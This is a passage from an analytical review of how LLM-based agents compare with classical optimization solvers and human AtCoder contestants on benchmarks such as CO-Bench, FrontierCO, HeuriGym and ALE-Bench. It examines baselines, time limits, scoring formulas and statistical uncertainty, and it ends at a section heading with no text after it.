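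### Reference values in FrontierCO

Feng and colleagues took most of their reference values from published papers and competition leaderboards, and checked them by running the baseline solvers on their own servers. When the values for a problem were missing or out of date, they ran the baseline solver for up to two hours, twice the time limit in the test.

| Problem | Source of the reference values | Baseline solver |
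|---|---|---|
| Independent set | Best-known values on IRIDIA's web pages | KaMIS |
| Dominating set | Two-hour runs of Gurobi | Gurobi |
| Traveling salesman | Known optima (easy), LKH website (hard) | LKH-3 |
| Vehicle routing | CVRPLib, an online archive | HGS |
| Facility location | Gurobi's optima (easy), two-hour runs of Gurobi (hard) | Gurobi |
| p-median | The best of GB21-MH's results and three papers from 2015 to 2021 | GB21-MH |
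| Flexible job shop | No specific source given | CPLEX |
| Steiner tree | The better of SCIP-Jack's one-hour result and the published value | SCIP-Jack |

For the hard facility-location instances, every published value that Feng and colleagues could find was worse than Gurobi's. Keeping these values as references would have made the agents look better than they were. Suppose the published cost of an instance is 102 and Gurobi finds a solution that costs 100. A program that reached 101 would appear to have set a record, even though Gurobi, an off-the-shelf solver, does better.

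When a solver supplies its own reference values, its gap measures only how much it gains from more time. Gurobi's average gap on the hard dominating-set graphs is 0.63%, with a standard deviation of 2.74 percentage points. With 20 graphs, a gap of about 12.6% on one and zero on the rest would produce these figures, so the second hour probably improved only one solution noticeably.

The other 19 solutions may not be optimal, because Feng and colleagues chose the graphs on which Gurobi's best solution was furthest from its proven bound after an hour. The references for hard facility location are more likely to be optimal. Gurobi's average running time there was 3,136 seconds, so it finished some instances in under an hour, and an exact solver normally stops early only once it has proved its solution optimal to within a small tolerance.

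The first eight of the 20 easy vehicle-routing instances originally limited the length of each route. Feng and colleagues dropped that limit but took the reference values from CVRPLib. If those values are for the original instances, a program could legitimately beat them, because removing the limit may allow better solutions.

### What the baseline solvers are built for

Five of the seven baseline solvers specialize in one problem or a family of related problems. KaMIS finds large independent sets by removing nodes it can immediately include in or exclude from a good solution, then running an evolutionary search on the remaining graph. LKH-3 improves a tour by exchanging several links at a time. HGS (hybrid genetic search) combines pairs of vehicle-routing plans and improves the results by local search. GB21-MH, made for p-median problems, combines heuristic steps with exact optimization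 of smaller subproblems. SCIP-Jack is an exact solver for Steiner trees.

The other two, Gurobi and CPLEX, are general commercial solvers. Gurobi handles problems that can be written as linear formulas with some whole-number variables. Feng and colleagues use CPLEX for constraint programming, which suits scheduling and works by repeatedly ruling out values that would violate a constraint.

Some of these solvers were better suited to the test instances than others. GB21-MH had an advantage on the hard p-median instances because Gnägi and Baumann introduced both in the same 2021 paper. HGS was less well suited to the hard vehicle-routing instances, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers. The version that Feng and colleagues cite dates from 2012, and its designers presented it as a method for routing with several depots or over several days. The instances come from a 2019 paper by Arnold, Gendreau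 and Sörensen on solving very large routing problems, whose method would have been an obvious second baseline. An agent's program that narrowly beats HGS on these instances has beaten a respected general routing solver, but not necessarily the best one available for problems of that size.

Feng and colleagues say that their baseline for job-shop scheduling is not the strongest known method. The best published results came from a method by Naderi and Roshanaei (2021), but its code is not public. They chose CPLEX because it had done consistently well against other commercial solvers and heuristics. For facility location, they allow several sites to share one customer's demand, a version that Gurobi already handles very well. They note that recent research has turned to the version in which a single site serves each customer.

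### Unequal running times in FrontierCO

Every solver could use one processor core for up to an hour per instance, but many of the baselines stopped much earlier.

| Solver | Type | Average seconds, easy set | Average seconds, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | Heuristic | 223 | 274 |
| LKH-3 | Heuristic | 65 | 21 |
| HGS | Heuristic | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| GB21-MH | Heuristic | 541 | 3,600 |
| Gurobi, dominating set | Exact | 3,600 | 3,600 |
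| Gurobi, facility location | Exact | 308 | 3,136 |
| CPLEX | Exact | 702 | 3,600 |
| SCIP-Jack | Exact | 22 | 717 |
| Agents' programs, all problems | Mostly heuristic | 3,600 | 3,600 |

These are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very long runs than ordinary averages do. Based on the reported spread, KaMIS's times on the easy set typically ranged from about 40 seconds to 21 minutes.

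The agents' programs may not have needed the full hour. Their instructions were to search until time ran out, so a program that found its best solution after five minutes would still run for the whole hour. The published results include only the final solutions, so they do not show how quickly the solutions improved.

When the exact solvers stop early, they have usually proved their solution optimal. But heuristics stop when they reach a preset limit, such as a number of trials, and might find a better solution with more time. This affects KaMIS and LKH-3 on both sets and GB21-MH on the easy set.

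LKH-3 would almost certainly have done better on the hard set with more time. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, it averaged 65 seconds on the full easy set and had a gap of only 0.03%. They also tested a fast mode on 11 of the easy instances, where it took at most five seconds per instance and had an average gap of about 1%. On the hard set, LKH-3 stopped after 21 seconds on average, even though the instances have up to 10 million cities. This suggests that Feng and colleagues used a much lighter setting there, although they do not say so. More time would only have increased LKH-3's lead, since its gap was already 2.9%, compared with 32% for the best agent.

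KaMIS is the only case in which a longer run could have changed the ranking. On the easy independent-set graphs, its average gap was 1.51%, compared with 1.30% for the best agent, Self-Refine with OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. Summed over the 36 graphs, the difference is about 7.6 percentage points. On a graph whose largest independent set has 18 nodes, finding one more node reduces the gap by 5.6 points, so KaMIS would have overtaken the agent if it had found one more node on each of two such graphs. Feng and colleagues don't report any longer runs of KaMIS, so we don't know whether it would have. On the hard graphs, KaMIS was ahead of all three agents after less than five minutes.

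The other case in which an agent beat the baseline was hard vehicle routing. HGS used the full hour there, so unequal time does not explain the result. The more serious doubt is whether HGS was the right baseline.

### How CO-Bench's baseline changed

Sun and colleagues describe CO-Bench's baseline differently in the 2025 preprint and the AAAI 2026 version. In the preprint, they call it a human expert, a role they played themselves. They spent up to 30 minutes on each problem and could use search engines, any software package and any AI system. In the AAAI version, they call it a classical solver baseline and say they spent about 30 minutes per problem testing existing solvers, choosing the best one and tuning its settings on the development set. Their examples are LKH for the traveling salesman problem, CPLEX for scheduling and Gurobi for independent set.

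| | Preprint, 2025 | AAAI version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the baseline | Human expert | Classical solver |
| Average score | 0.8025 | 0.797 |
| Problems without a failure on any test instance | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Test instances within 1% of the best-known value | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Problems on which greedy refinement beat it | 69.4% | 69.4% |

Both descriptions almost certainly refer to the same programs. The figures in the table are evidence of this, and each of the 20 models and agents that appear in both versions beats the baseline on the same share of problems in both. The descriptions are also compatible, since an expert with half an hour and access to any package would often start from an existing solver. The average score fell slightly, by about as much as a 0.2 drop on a single problem would cause, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why.

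But the new name is likely to change how readers understand the main claim, that agents won on 25 of the 36 problems. In the preprint, the agents beat what a knowledgeable person could put together in half an hour. In the AAAI version, they "outperformed classical solvers", which sounds as if they beat the best software that operations researchers have built. The evidence supports only the preprint's claim. The baseline came within 1% of the best-known value on only 39% of the test instances, so better solutions were already on record for most instances, although some may have taken far longer than ten seconds to find.

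Greedy refinement with the early-2025 model o3-mini beat the baseline on 25 problems, where beating it means getting a higher average score, by any margin. Some of these wins may come from the 14 problems on which the baseline failed at least once. Even if greedy refinement won on all 14, its other 11 wins were on problems where the baseline never failed. The number of wins on such problems is therefore between 11 and 22, and the exact figure could be determined from the baseline's per-problem scores.

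The two sides also put in different kinds of effort. The agent submitted 64 programs per problem and got a development score for each, while the researchers had half an hour. This comparison may be useful to a company that needs a decent program quickly. But half an hour is far too short to test whether agents have overtaken the specialists, since the leading solvers took years to develop.

### Why Gurobi and OR-Tools scored only about 0.3

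The preprint also includes results for two general solvers on their own. Gurobi scored 0.316 and Google's OR-Tools 0.301, both well below o3-mini's 0.571 with a single answer. Sun and colleagues had o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, draft the code that prepared the problems for the solvers, then corrected and completed it by hand. The AAAI version omits both results.

Sun and colleagues do not explain the low scores, but failures to return a feasible solution probably account for most of the shortfall. Gurobi returned feasible solutions for every test instance on only nine of the 36 problems, and OR-Tools on only three. Gurobi came within 1% of the best-known value on 19% of the instances. Its average score was 0.316, so it must have averaged only about 0.16 on the rest. Feasible solutions usually score much higher than that, so Gurobi probably scored zero on many of these instances.

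Such failures are likely because a general solver has only ten seconds on one processor core to read the instance, build a system of formulas that may have many thousands of variables, and find a feasible solution. Some of the problems, such as packing circles into a larger circle, are also hard to express in the linear formulas these solvers handle best. The researchers had to formulate 36 problems, and a clumsy formulation can slow a solver down a great deal.

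In FrontierCO, Gurobi ran for up to an hour and found better solutions to the hard facility-location instances than any in the literature. Its score of 0.316 in CO-Bench therefore mostly reflects the short time limit and the quickly written formulations. The researchers' own baseline, which also used Gurobi for some problems, scored about 0.8 under the same limit because they could choose a suitable tool for each problem and tune it.

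### HeuriGym's expert programs

HeuriGym has no separate baseline, because its expert programs also supply the reference values. According to *HeuriGym*, these programs are often heuristics designed for a single problem, and their results are the best known in the literature. For problems that can be written as integer linear programs, the suite also includes versions for solvers like Gurobi, but only to show how far the heuristics are from the optimum on small instances.

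ABC, the expert program for technology mapping, shows how demanding this standard is. To handle large circuits, the 2005 program keeps only a limited number of the most promising candidates for each lookup table. It is therefore also a heuristic, and another program could in principle beat it. The best models of 2025 reached about 60% of ABC's performance, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to its many specialized optimizations and efficient code.

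A second person checked each expert program against its published results, so a badly configured expert program is unlikely to have inflated the models' scores. That risk remains in *CO-Bench*, where the researchers chose and tuned the baseline themselves. The expert programs' published results may, however, depend on more computing power than the models' programs had. For global routing, recent contests have encouraged methods that use graphics processors, while the programs in *HeuriGym* run on at most eight CPU cores.

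### Python against compiled code

The agents in FrontierCO write Python, while LKH-3, KaMIS and most other leading solvers are written in C or C++. Because this affects running times, Feng and colleagues rank solvers by their gaps and report times only for information. The choice of language still affects the gaps, because a faster program can try more changes within a fixed time limit and so tends to find better solutions.

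Simple loops often run tens of times slower in Python than in C. If the factor is 50, LKH-3's 21 seconds equal about 17 minutes of Python, and KaMIS's 223 seconds on the easy graphs equal about three hours, which is longer than the full hour that the agents' programs ran. An agent can avoid part of this slowdown by using libraries such as NumPy, which run compiled code internally.

The handicap makes it hard to tell whether the agent's algorithm is as good as the expert's, because a good algorithm in slow code can lose to a mediocre one in fast code. Researchers could separate algorithm quality from code speed by translating the agents' best programs into C++, without changing the algorithms, and running them against the same solvers. A company that only wants to know which program gives better routes within an hour can ignore the handicap.

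## How agents compare with classical solvers on the three suites

The best agents scored slightly higher than the classical baseline in CO-Bench but well below programs written by experts in HeuriGym and FrontierCO. All these results come from models released between late 2024 and mid-2025.

### CO-Bench

In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues tested agents that used o3-mini, a model from early 2025. FunSearch had an average score of 0.842, greedy refinement 0.840 and the classical baseline 0.797. Greedy refinement came within 1% of the best-known value on 44.8% of the instances, compared with 39.4% for the baseline.

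With a single answer per problem, no model reached the baseline's average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest at 0.651, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest at 0.123. FunSearch and greedy refinement, which make repeated attempts, overtook the baseline after about ten steps.

Greedy refinement had a higher average than the baseline on 25 of the 36 problems, FunSearch on 23 and EoH on 20. The other five agents did so on fewer than half, from 16 for ReEvo and Monte Carlo tree search down to three for Chain of Experts. One caption in the paper calls these figures shares of test instances, but the definition of the measure and the count of 25 both show that they are shares of problems.

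In the extended version of the paper, Sun and colleagues list each problem's scores. The table gives the scores for the first 14 problems in alphabetical order.

| Problem | Baseline | Greedy refinement | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 0.599 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Assignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assortment | 0.322 | 0.105 | 0.362 |
| Bin packing | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.956 |
| Capacitated warehouse location | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
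| Common due date scheduling | 0.919 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Constrained guillotine cutting | 0.784 | 0.982 | 0.956 |
| Constrained non-guillotine cutting | 0.559 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| Container loading | 0.097 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Container loading with weight limits | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.292 |
| Corporate structuring | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.778 |
| Crew scheduling | 0.455 | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| Equitable partitioning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
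| Euclidean Steiner tree | 0.978 | 0.697 or less | 0.697 |

Greedy refinement's exact score on the last problem is 0.688. It beat the baseline on ten of these 14 problems, tied on two and lost on two. It did best where the baseline was weak, winning seven of the eight problems on which the baseline scored below 0.9. Where the baseline scored above 0.9 but not perfectly, greedy refinement won three and lost one. It also lost on flow shop scheduling, the next problem alphabetically, where it scored 0.846 and the baseline scored 0.922.

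Some of the wins are weak evidence that the agent's program is good. In container loading, the program must fill as much of a container as possible with boxes. Greedy refinement beat the baseline there by 0.189 to 0.097, but best-of-64 scored 0.816 with the same model. With weight limits added, greedy refinement won with a score of 0.079, and a planner could use neither the winning program nor the losing one.

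Four problems also account for most of FunSearch's lead in the overall average. The lead adds up to about 1.6 points over all 36 problems, and 1.2 of those points come from aircraft landing, non-guillotine cutting and the two container-loading problems. On the 22 problems outside the table, FunSearch must have averaged about 0.90 and the baseline about 0.88.

A low score can also come from the scoring formula, which magnifies small differences when the best-known value is close to zero. In the assortment problem, the objective value is the percentage of stock material wasted. If the best-known layout wastes 2% and a program's layout wastes 6%, the program scores only 0.33, although it uses 94% of the material compared with 98%. The baseline's score of 0.322 may therefore understate the quality of its layouts.

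The Euclidean Steiner problem is the reverse case, in which the agents lose by a large margin that probably has little to do with the quality of their solutions. The task is to connect points in the plane by the shortest possible network, adding extra junctions where they help. The best network without extra junctions is provably at most about 21% longer than the optimum, so a program that returned that network would score at least 0.82 under the printed formula. Greedy refinement and FunSearch scored below 0.70, so if the code follows that formula, their programs must have failed on some instances.

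### The three best-known values

Sun and colleagues also report that programs written by language models surpassed the best-known solutions on three problems. They do not name the problems, give the improved values or describe an independent check. It is unclear whether "surpassed" refers to the average across a problem's instances or to a single instance.

No score in the table exceeds 1, but the printed formula cannot produce a higher score, so the table does not show whether any agent beat a reference solution. If any did, the most plausible cases are problems whose reference values come from a few heuristic studies. For packing circles, rectangles and squares into a larger circle, for example, the suite draws on two papers by López and Beasley from 2016 and 2018. Few people have tried to improve such values, so they may be possible to beat, unlike the optimal tour of a famous traveling-salesman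 instance. In these packing problems, however, a verifier's tolerance for small overlaps could also create a false record.

Anyone could check the claim quickly if Sun and colleagues published the three solutions. For a circle packing, they would publish a list of centres and radii, which a second program could test with exact arithmetic. Without the solutions, the claim is weaker evidence than the comparison with the baseline, which at least has a score for each problem.

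### HeuriGym

The best models of 2025 scored about 0.6 on HeuriGym's QYI, where 1 is expert performance. They included OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score at 0.62.

The overall score doesn't show how uneven o4-mini-high's results were across problems. Global routing and pickup and delivery make up a quarter of the suite, and the model solved only one instance across the two. Even if it had matched the experts on every other problem, it would have scored at most 0.76 overall. Its actual score of about 0.6 implies an average QYI of roughly 0.8 on the other seven problems.

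On most problems, o4-mini-high was moderately behind the experts, but it failed almost completely on two. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nearly all the pickup and delivery instances, so choosing the better of the two models' programs for each problem would have given better results than using either model alone.

HeuriGym gives a program that beats the expert the same score as one that matches it, so its scores could not show a result like CO-Bench's 25 wins.

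### FrontierCO

In FrontierCO, all three agents used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and every solver had up to an hour per instance. An agent beat the classical solver on two of the 16 test sets. The figures below are average primal gaps, so lower is better.

| Problem and test set | Classical solver | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set, easy | KaMIS: 1.51% | Best agent (Self-Refine): 1.30% |
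| Dominating set, hard | Gurobi: 0.63% | Two agents below 8%, FunSearch 95% |
| Traveling salesman, hard | LKH-3: 2.89% | 32% to 38% |
| Vehicle routing, hard | HGS: 6.74% | Best agent (FunSearch): 6.52% |
| Facility location, easy | Gurobi: 0% | Self-Refine: 27.1% |
| p-median, hard | GB21-MH: 0.32% | 71% to 77% |

On flexible job shop and Steiner tree, no agent beat the classical solver on either the easy or the hard set.

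Both wins are much smaller than the spread of gaps across instances. On hard vehicle routing, FunSearch led HGS by an average of 0.22 percentage points over ten instances, so HGS would have tied if its gap on a single instance had been 2.2 points smaller. Comparing the classical solver with the best of three agents also favours the agents, because the lowest of three uncertain results tends to be low partly by luck.

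On the hard p-median instances, where the agents lost heavily, their programs often returned no feasible solution, and each such failure counts as a gap of 100%. For example, a program that failed on eight of the 12 instances and had a gap of 13% on the other four would have an average gap of 71%.

The size of these instances easily explains such failures. The largest has 498,378 sites, so a program that stores the distance between every pair needs about 248 billion numbers, which take around 2 terabytes of memory at the usual precision. A programmer who expected large instances would compute only the distances between nearby sites.

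Failures probably explain part of the result on hard tours too. The simple rule of always driving to the nearest unvisited city typically gives tours about 25% longer than the optimum, or a primal gap of 20%. A program with an hour to improve its tours would be unlikely to do worse than this on every instance. Failures on five of the 19 instances and a gap of about 8% on the rest would also produce an average of 32%.

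One problem can therefore dominate an agent's overall result. ReEvo's average gap on the eight hard sets was 19.3%, but without p-median, where its gap was about 71%, the average falls to (8 × 19.3 − 71)/7 ≈ 11.9%. The lower figure is the better guide to what ReEvo's programs achieved on a typical hard set, although it omits real failures on p-median, and leaving out the worst problem would improve any agent's average.

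### Why CO-Bench and FrontierCO point in different directions

The agents' own scores were about the same in both suites. Subtracting CO-Bench's ratio from 1 gives a primal gap, which puts the results of the three shared procedures on the same scale.

| Search procedure | CO-Bench score (o3-mini) | FrontierCO gap (o4-mini) | FrontierCO gap as a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 0.842 | 20.4% | 0.796 |
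| Greedy refinement (Self-Refine) | 0.840 | 15.1% | 0.849 |
| ReEvo | 0.774 | 13.3% | 0.867 |

The three agents averaged 0.82 in CO-Bench and 0.84 in FrontierCO. The classical scores differed much more. CO-Bench's baseline scored 0.797, while FrontierCO's classical gaps in the previous table are all at most 7%, which corresponds to scores of at least 0.93. This comparison is rough because the problems, models and time limits also differ between the suites, but it suggests that the agents scored below the classical solvers in FrontierCO mainly because those solvers were stronger than CO-Bench's baseline.

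Facility location allows a more direct comparison, since both suites include the version in which several sites can share a customer's demand. Greedy refinement had similar average gaps in the two suites, about 25% in CO-Bench and 27% on FrontierCO's easy set. It narrowly beat the CO-Bench baseline, which had a gap of 30%, but clearly lost to Gurobi, which found the optimum of every easy instance in FrontierCO.

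In CO-Bench, all the programs for this problem, including the baseline, scored between 0.66 and 0.75, apart from one agent's, which scored zero. Because the programs were written independently, such similar scores suggest a shared cause, such as a group of instances that none of them could solve in ten seconds or incorrect reference values. If so, the baseline's 30% gap makes it look weaker than it was.

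Instance size does not seem to be the main reason the agents lost, because the classical solvers were also unbeaten on seven of the eight easy sets. Many of the easy instances are no larger than those in CO-Bench. ReEvo did clearly do worse on the hard instances, with an average gap of 19.3%. Its overall gap of 13.3% implies an average of about 7.3% on the easy ones.

A short time limit may help agents against exact solvers, but it gives them little advantage over a fast, specialized heuristic. Gurobi took about five minutes on average for the easy facility-location instances, so a ten-second limit would probably have left some of them unsolved. LKH-3 would have been affected far less, since its fast mode came within about 1% of the best-known tours in at most five seconds.

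*HeuriGym* gives this view some independent support. Six of its nine problems have the same ten-second limit as CO-Bench, and its agents still fell short of the experts. The evidence is inconclusive because the experts' reference solutions may have taken longer than ten seconds to compute.

A better test would vary the time limit and the baseline solver while keeping the agents' programs and the instances fixed. For instance, Sun and colleagues could rerun their 36 final programs for an hour each and compare them with the best specialized solver for each problem, run for both ten seconds and an hour. That would show how much of the agents' lead comes from the time limit and how much from the choice of baseline.

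### How much another run could change

A language model usually writes a different program each time, so repeating the whole search could lead to a different final program. Neither CO-Bench nor FrontierCO reports how much an agent's score varies between repeated searches. FrontierCO does report standard deviations, but they describe the spread across instances for one program.

In Sun and colleagues' extended version, the score on a single problem could change which agent ranks first. In constrained guillotine cutting, the task is to cut valuable pieces out of a sheet using only straight cuts from edge to edge. Greedy refinement, FunSearch and AIDE scored above 0.9 on this problem, while the other four agents with per-problem results, including EoH, scored zero. If EoH's program had scored 0.95 instead, its overall average would have risen from 0.840 to 0.866, the highest of any agent.

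The typical standard deviation of these seven agents' scores on each of the 14 problems in the table is about 0.20. If repeated searches by one agent varied this much and independently on each problem, the standard deviation of its average over 36 problems would be roughly 0.20/√36 ≈ 0.033. FunSearch's lead of 0.045 over the baseline is about 1.4 times that, which is too little to rule out luck.

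This estimate is probably too high, because some of the spread comes from real differences between the search procedures. If the true figure were 0.10 per problem, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.017, and the lead would be much harder to explain by chance. Without repeated searches, there is no good way to choose between the two figures.

The number of wins is stronger evidence than the average. If greedy refinement and the baseline were equally likely to win each problem, greedy refinement would win 25 or more of the 36 only about 1.4% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because greedy refinement had the most wins of eight agents, and the top agent is more likely to have been lucky. Still, FunSearch won 23 problems and EoH won 20, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one search. There are still doubts about what it means to beat this particular baseline.

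Chance matters more in FrontierCO because it has only eight problems. With the same standard deviation of 0.20 per problem, the average would vary by 0.20/√8, or about seven percentage points. That is as large as the difference between ReEvo's 13.3% and FunSearch's 20.4%. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the agents' losses on hard p-median, where all three had gaps above 70%.

Repeating a search three to five times would show whether the scores are stable, but a single FrontierCO search can take days of processor time. Researchers could avoid most of the extra computation by repeating the search only on the problems where the agents' results differed most, such as dominating set.

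### Comparison with neural solvers

Both suites from Carnegie Mellon University also compare agents with neural networks trained to solve particular optimization problems. Sun and colleagues tested the agents' programs on random traveling-salesman instances and random graphs used in earlier papers on neural solvers, and took the networks' results from those papers.

| Solver | Tour length, 1,000 cities | Tour length, 10,000 cities | Independent set, small graphs | Independent set, large graphs |
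|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIMES (2022) | 26.4 | 85.8 | 42.1 | 332 |
| DIFUSCO (2023) | 23.5 | 73.9 | 41.1 | Not given |
| T2T (2023) | 23.3 | Not given | 41.4 | Not given |
| Greedy refinement | 24.4 | 77.7 | 42.4 | 354 |
| FunSearch | 25.3 | 80.2 | 41.7 | 356 |

Greedy refinement's tours were about 5% longer than the best neural result at both sizes. On the large graphs, both agents found independent sets 7% larger than those of DIMES. Sun and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the agents often outperformed neural solvers on both problems under similar time budgets. The AAAI version is more accurate: the agents did better on independent set and worse on tours.

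The agents were often faster. For the tours with 10,000 cities, greedy refinement took 2.5 minutes and DIFUSCO took 6.7 hours. These times come from different papers and probably different hardware, so small differences aren't meaningful, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 160-fold difference.

The table doesn't show how either approach compares with the best classical solvers, because it leaves out LKH-3 and KaMIS, the specialized programs that FrontierCO uses for these two problems. The only classical solver in the original comparison is Gurobi, which found independent sets of 41.4 nodes on the small graphs.

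FrontierCO fills this gap. In their conference slides, Feng and colleagues count 23 approaches: seven classical solvers, three agents and 13 neural methods. Each could use one CPU core, one GPU and one hour per instance. They call this a level playing field, but the GPU mainly helps the neural methods, since most classical solvers run only on the CPU.

The ranking of agents and neural networks can change on real and very large instances. On the hard traveling-salesman instances, the neural network LEHD had an average gap of 77%, about twice the agents' 32% to 38%. The classical solver LKH-3 did far better than both.

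### Scores since the original papers

The published results have changed little since. In February 2026, the leaderboard on Sun and colleagues' project page still contained only the results from their paper. All of its agents used o3-mini, and its newest single-answer models dated from early 2025. The ICLR 2026 versions of HeuriGym and FrontierCO also use models from 2025 or earlier. *HeuriGym* gives o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro as its leading examples.

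Those models are more than a year old, and developers have since released several stronger generations. The scores show what agents could do in the first half of 2025, so they don't establish whether a current agent would still lose to LKH-3 on large tours or fail on global routing.

A better model could easily overturn some of the old results, because one better program can greatly change an agent's average. If ReEvo had written a p-median program with a 20% gap on the hard set, its average gap over the eight hard sets would have been 12.9% instead of 19.3%.

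On FrontierCO's easy tour and facility-location instances, the classical solvers are already at or very near the optimum. A newer agent can do little more than match their solution quality, so any further advantage would have to come from speed.

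## How agents compare with people in timed optimization contests

CO-Bench, HeuriGym and FrontierCO compare agents with existing software or with programs that the researchers supplied. Programming contests let researchers compare agents with hundreds of skilled people who work on the same new problem with the same deadline. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, into a benchmark. AtCoder built the benchmark with Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company whose own agent has also entered contests live.

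### How a contest works

About 1,000 people typically take part in an AtCoder Heuristic Contest, working on one new optimization problem that the organizers publish at the start. AtCoder runs each submitted program on 50 to 300 hidden inputs, with a limit of 2 to 10 seconds per input, and shows the score on a public leaderboard. Contestants get a tool that generates inputs and another that draws their solutions, so they can test programs on their own computers and submit better versions until the contest ends.

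Short contests last about four hours, and the leaderboard at the end is final. Long contests last one to two weeks, and afterwards the organizers run the programs on a larger set of new inputs, so a program tuned to the original inputs may drop in the ranking.

In AHC006, one of the short contests, a program has two seconds to choose exactly 50 of 1,000 orders and plan a courier's route through a square city 800 units on each side. Each order has a restaurant and a delivery address, and the courier must visit the restaurant first. He starts and ends at an office in the centre and can carry any number of meals. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the orders alone.

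A route of length T scores 10⁸/(1,000 + T) points. Two random points in the city are on average 533 units apart along the street grid, so a program that picks 50 orders at random and serves them one after another travels about 54,000 units and scores about 1,800 points. If the courier collects all 50 meals before delivering any, a good route is roughly 11,000 units long and scores about 8,300. A better program would also choose orders that lie close to a common loop. A route of 4,000 units would score 20,000 and one of 3,000 units 25,000, so each unit saved is worth more as the route gets shorter. The final score is the sum over 100 inputs, but a failure on any one of them makes it zero.

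### From a score to a rating

ALE-Bench runs the agent's program on the original hidden inputs and works out where it would have placed in the contest. Unlike gap-based scores, this placement doesn't require a best-known solution. ALE-Bench then converts the rank into AtCoder's "performance", a number that usually lies between 0 and 3,500. The conversion resembles the Elo system in chess and takes into account how strong the other contestants were. A program that would have finished 100th gets about the same performance as the person who finished 100th.

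AtCoder combines a person's performances over many contests into a rating. The formula rewards high performances and hardly penalizes low ones, because AtCoder wants people to try risky ideas and to enter even when they don't expect to do well. Imajuku and colleagues advise against using the rating to judge AI systems and recommend a plain average of performances instead.

In the simplest setting, each of 22 models could revise its program up to four times, but only until it ran without errors on the test inputs. OpenAI's o3-high did best, with an average performance of 1,044. Four models also spent up to four hours per problem improving their programs, using scores on 50 public inputs as feedback. The results below are for programs in C++, and all the models date from 2025.

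| | Average, first working program | Average after refinement | Rating after refinement | Problems with a performance of 1,600 or more, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | 2,104 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | 1,960 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 | 1,891 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 1,636 | 17.5% |
| Human contestants | – | 1,260 | 1,414 | 23.8% |

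The last row gives averages for people who had entered at least five contests. DeepSeek-R1's average performance was slightly below theirs, but its rating was almost 500 points higher.

### What the rating conceals

o4-mini-high was in the top 11.8% of active contestants by rating and the top 22.3% by average performance. Imajuku and colleagues compared its results with those of people in different rating bands.

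| | o4-mini-high | People rated 2,050–2,150 | People rated 1,600–1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1,520 | 1,653 | 1,408 |
| 1,600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% | 33.9% |
| 2,000 or more | 15.0% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| 2,400 or more | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

The model had excellent results about as often as people with its own rating, but it had good results only as often as people rated 400 points lower. It had also attempted all 40 problems, while people in its rating band had entered 27 contests on average. High results count most toward the rating, so each extra contest is another chance to raise it.

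The choice of problems can also change how an agent ranks against people. ALE-Bench has a smaller version with ten relatively difficult problems. When Imajuku and colleagues rescored o4-mini-high's existing programs on those ten alone, its average performance fell by 109 points to 1,411, but its rating fell by 718 points to 1,386. That moved it from the top 11.8% to the top 48.2%.

Results for individual problems were even more uneven. On the courier problem, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had performances between 2,440 and 2,472, in the second-highest of AtCoder's eight tiers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had a performance of 123 on one other problem and −70 on another, while o4-mini-high exceeded 2,200 on both. According to Imajuku and colleagues, Gemini sometimes submitted programs that used nearly all the allowed time, for example 1.98 of 2 seconds. An experienced contestant would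 leave a larger margin, because a slight delay on a few inputs was enough to reduce the whole score to zero.

The models also did better in short contests than in long ones. For example, o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 in short contests and 1,307 in long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that a model can try far more programs in four hours than a person can, while people in long contests develop more sophisticated solutions. However, the comparison is unequal because the models had four hours for every problem, while people had between 199 and 367 hours in the long contests. More time might not have helped the models much, since o4-mini-high's score on at least one long problem barely improved during its four hours, but we can't tell from this experiment.

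Like CO-Bench's Bradley-Terry score, a rank also ignores the margin between two programs.

### What ALE-Agent added

Unlike the plain refinement loop, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent puts expert advice in its prompts about methods that often work in these contests, such as simulated annealing, and gives the model three turns to carry out each idea. It also searches more widely. At each step it picks the most promising program so far, requests 30 different revisions in parallel and tests them on 50 inputs. It never picks the same program twice, which keeps it from spending the whole contest on one idea.

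Imajuku and colleagues added these features one at a time on the ten-problem version, using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Set-up | Short contests | Long contests | Overall | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refinement loop | 1,160 | 1,237 | 1,198 | $11 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $8 |
| With advice and three turns | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11 |
| With wide search as well | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100 |

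The full agent averaged 681 points more than the plain loop with the same model, but it cost nine times as much and wrote about 1,000 programs per problem. Imajuku and colleagues did not test the plain loop with a $100 budget, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the search method and how much from the larger number of attempts. They also ran each set-up only once. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, did worse than the plain loop with all three models tested, apparently because it often stopped early.

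The full agent's results still varied widely between contests. Its program for the AHC039 contest achieved a performance of 2,880, equivalent to fifth place, and AtCoder's system confirmed the score after the contest. On AHC008, a long contest, the agent reached 1,189, slightly below the average human performance.

### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

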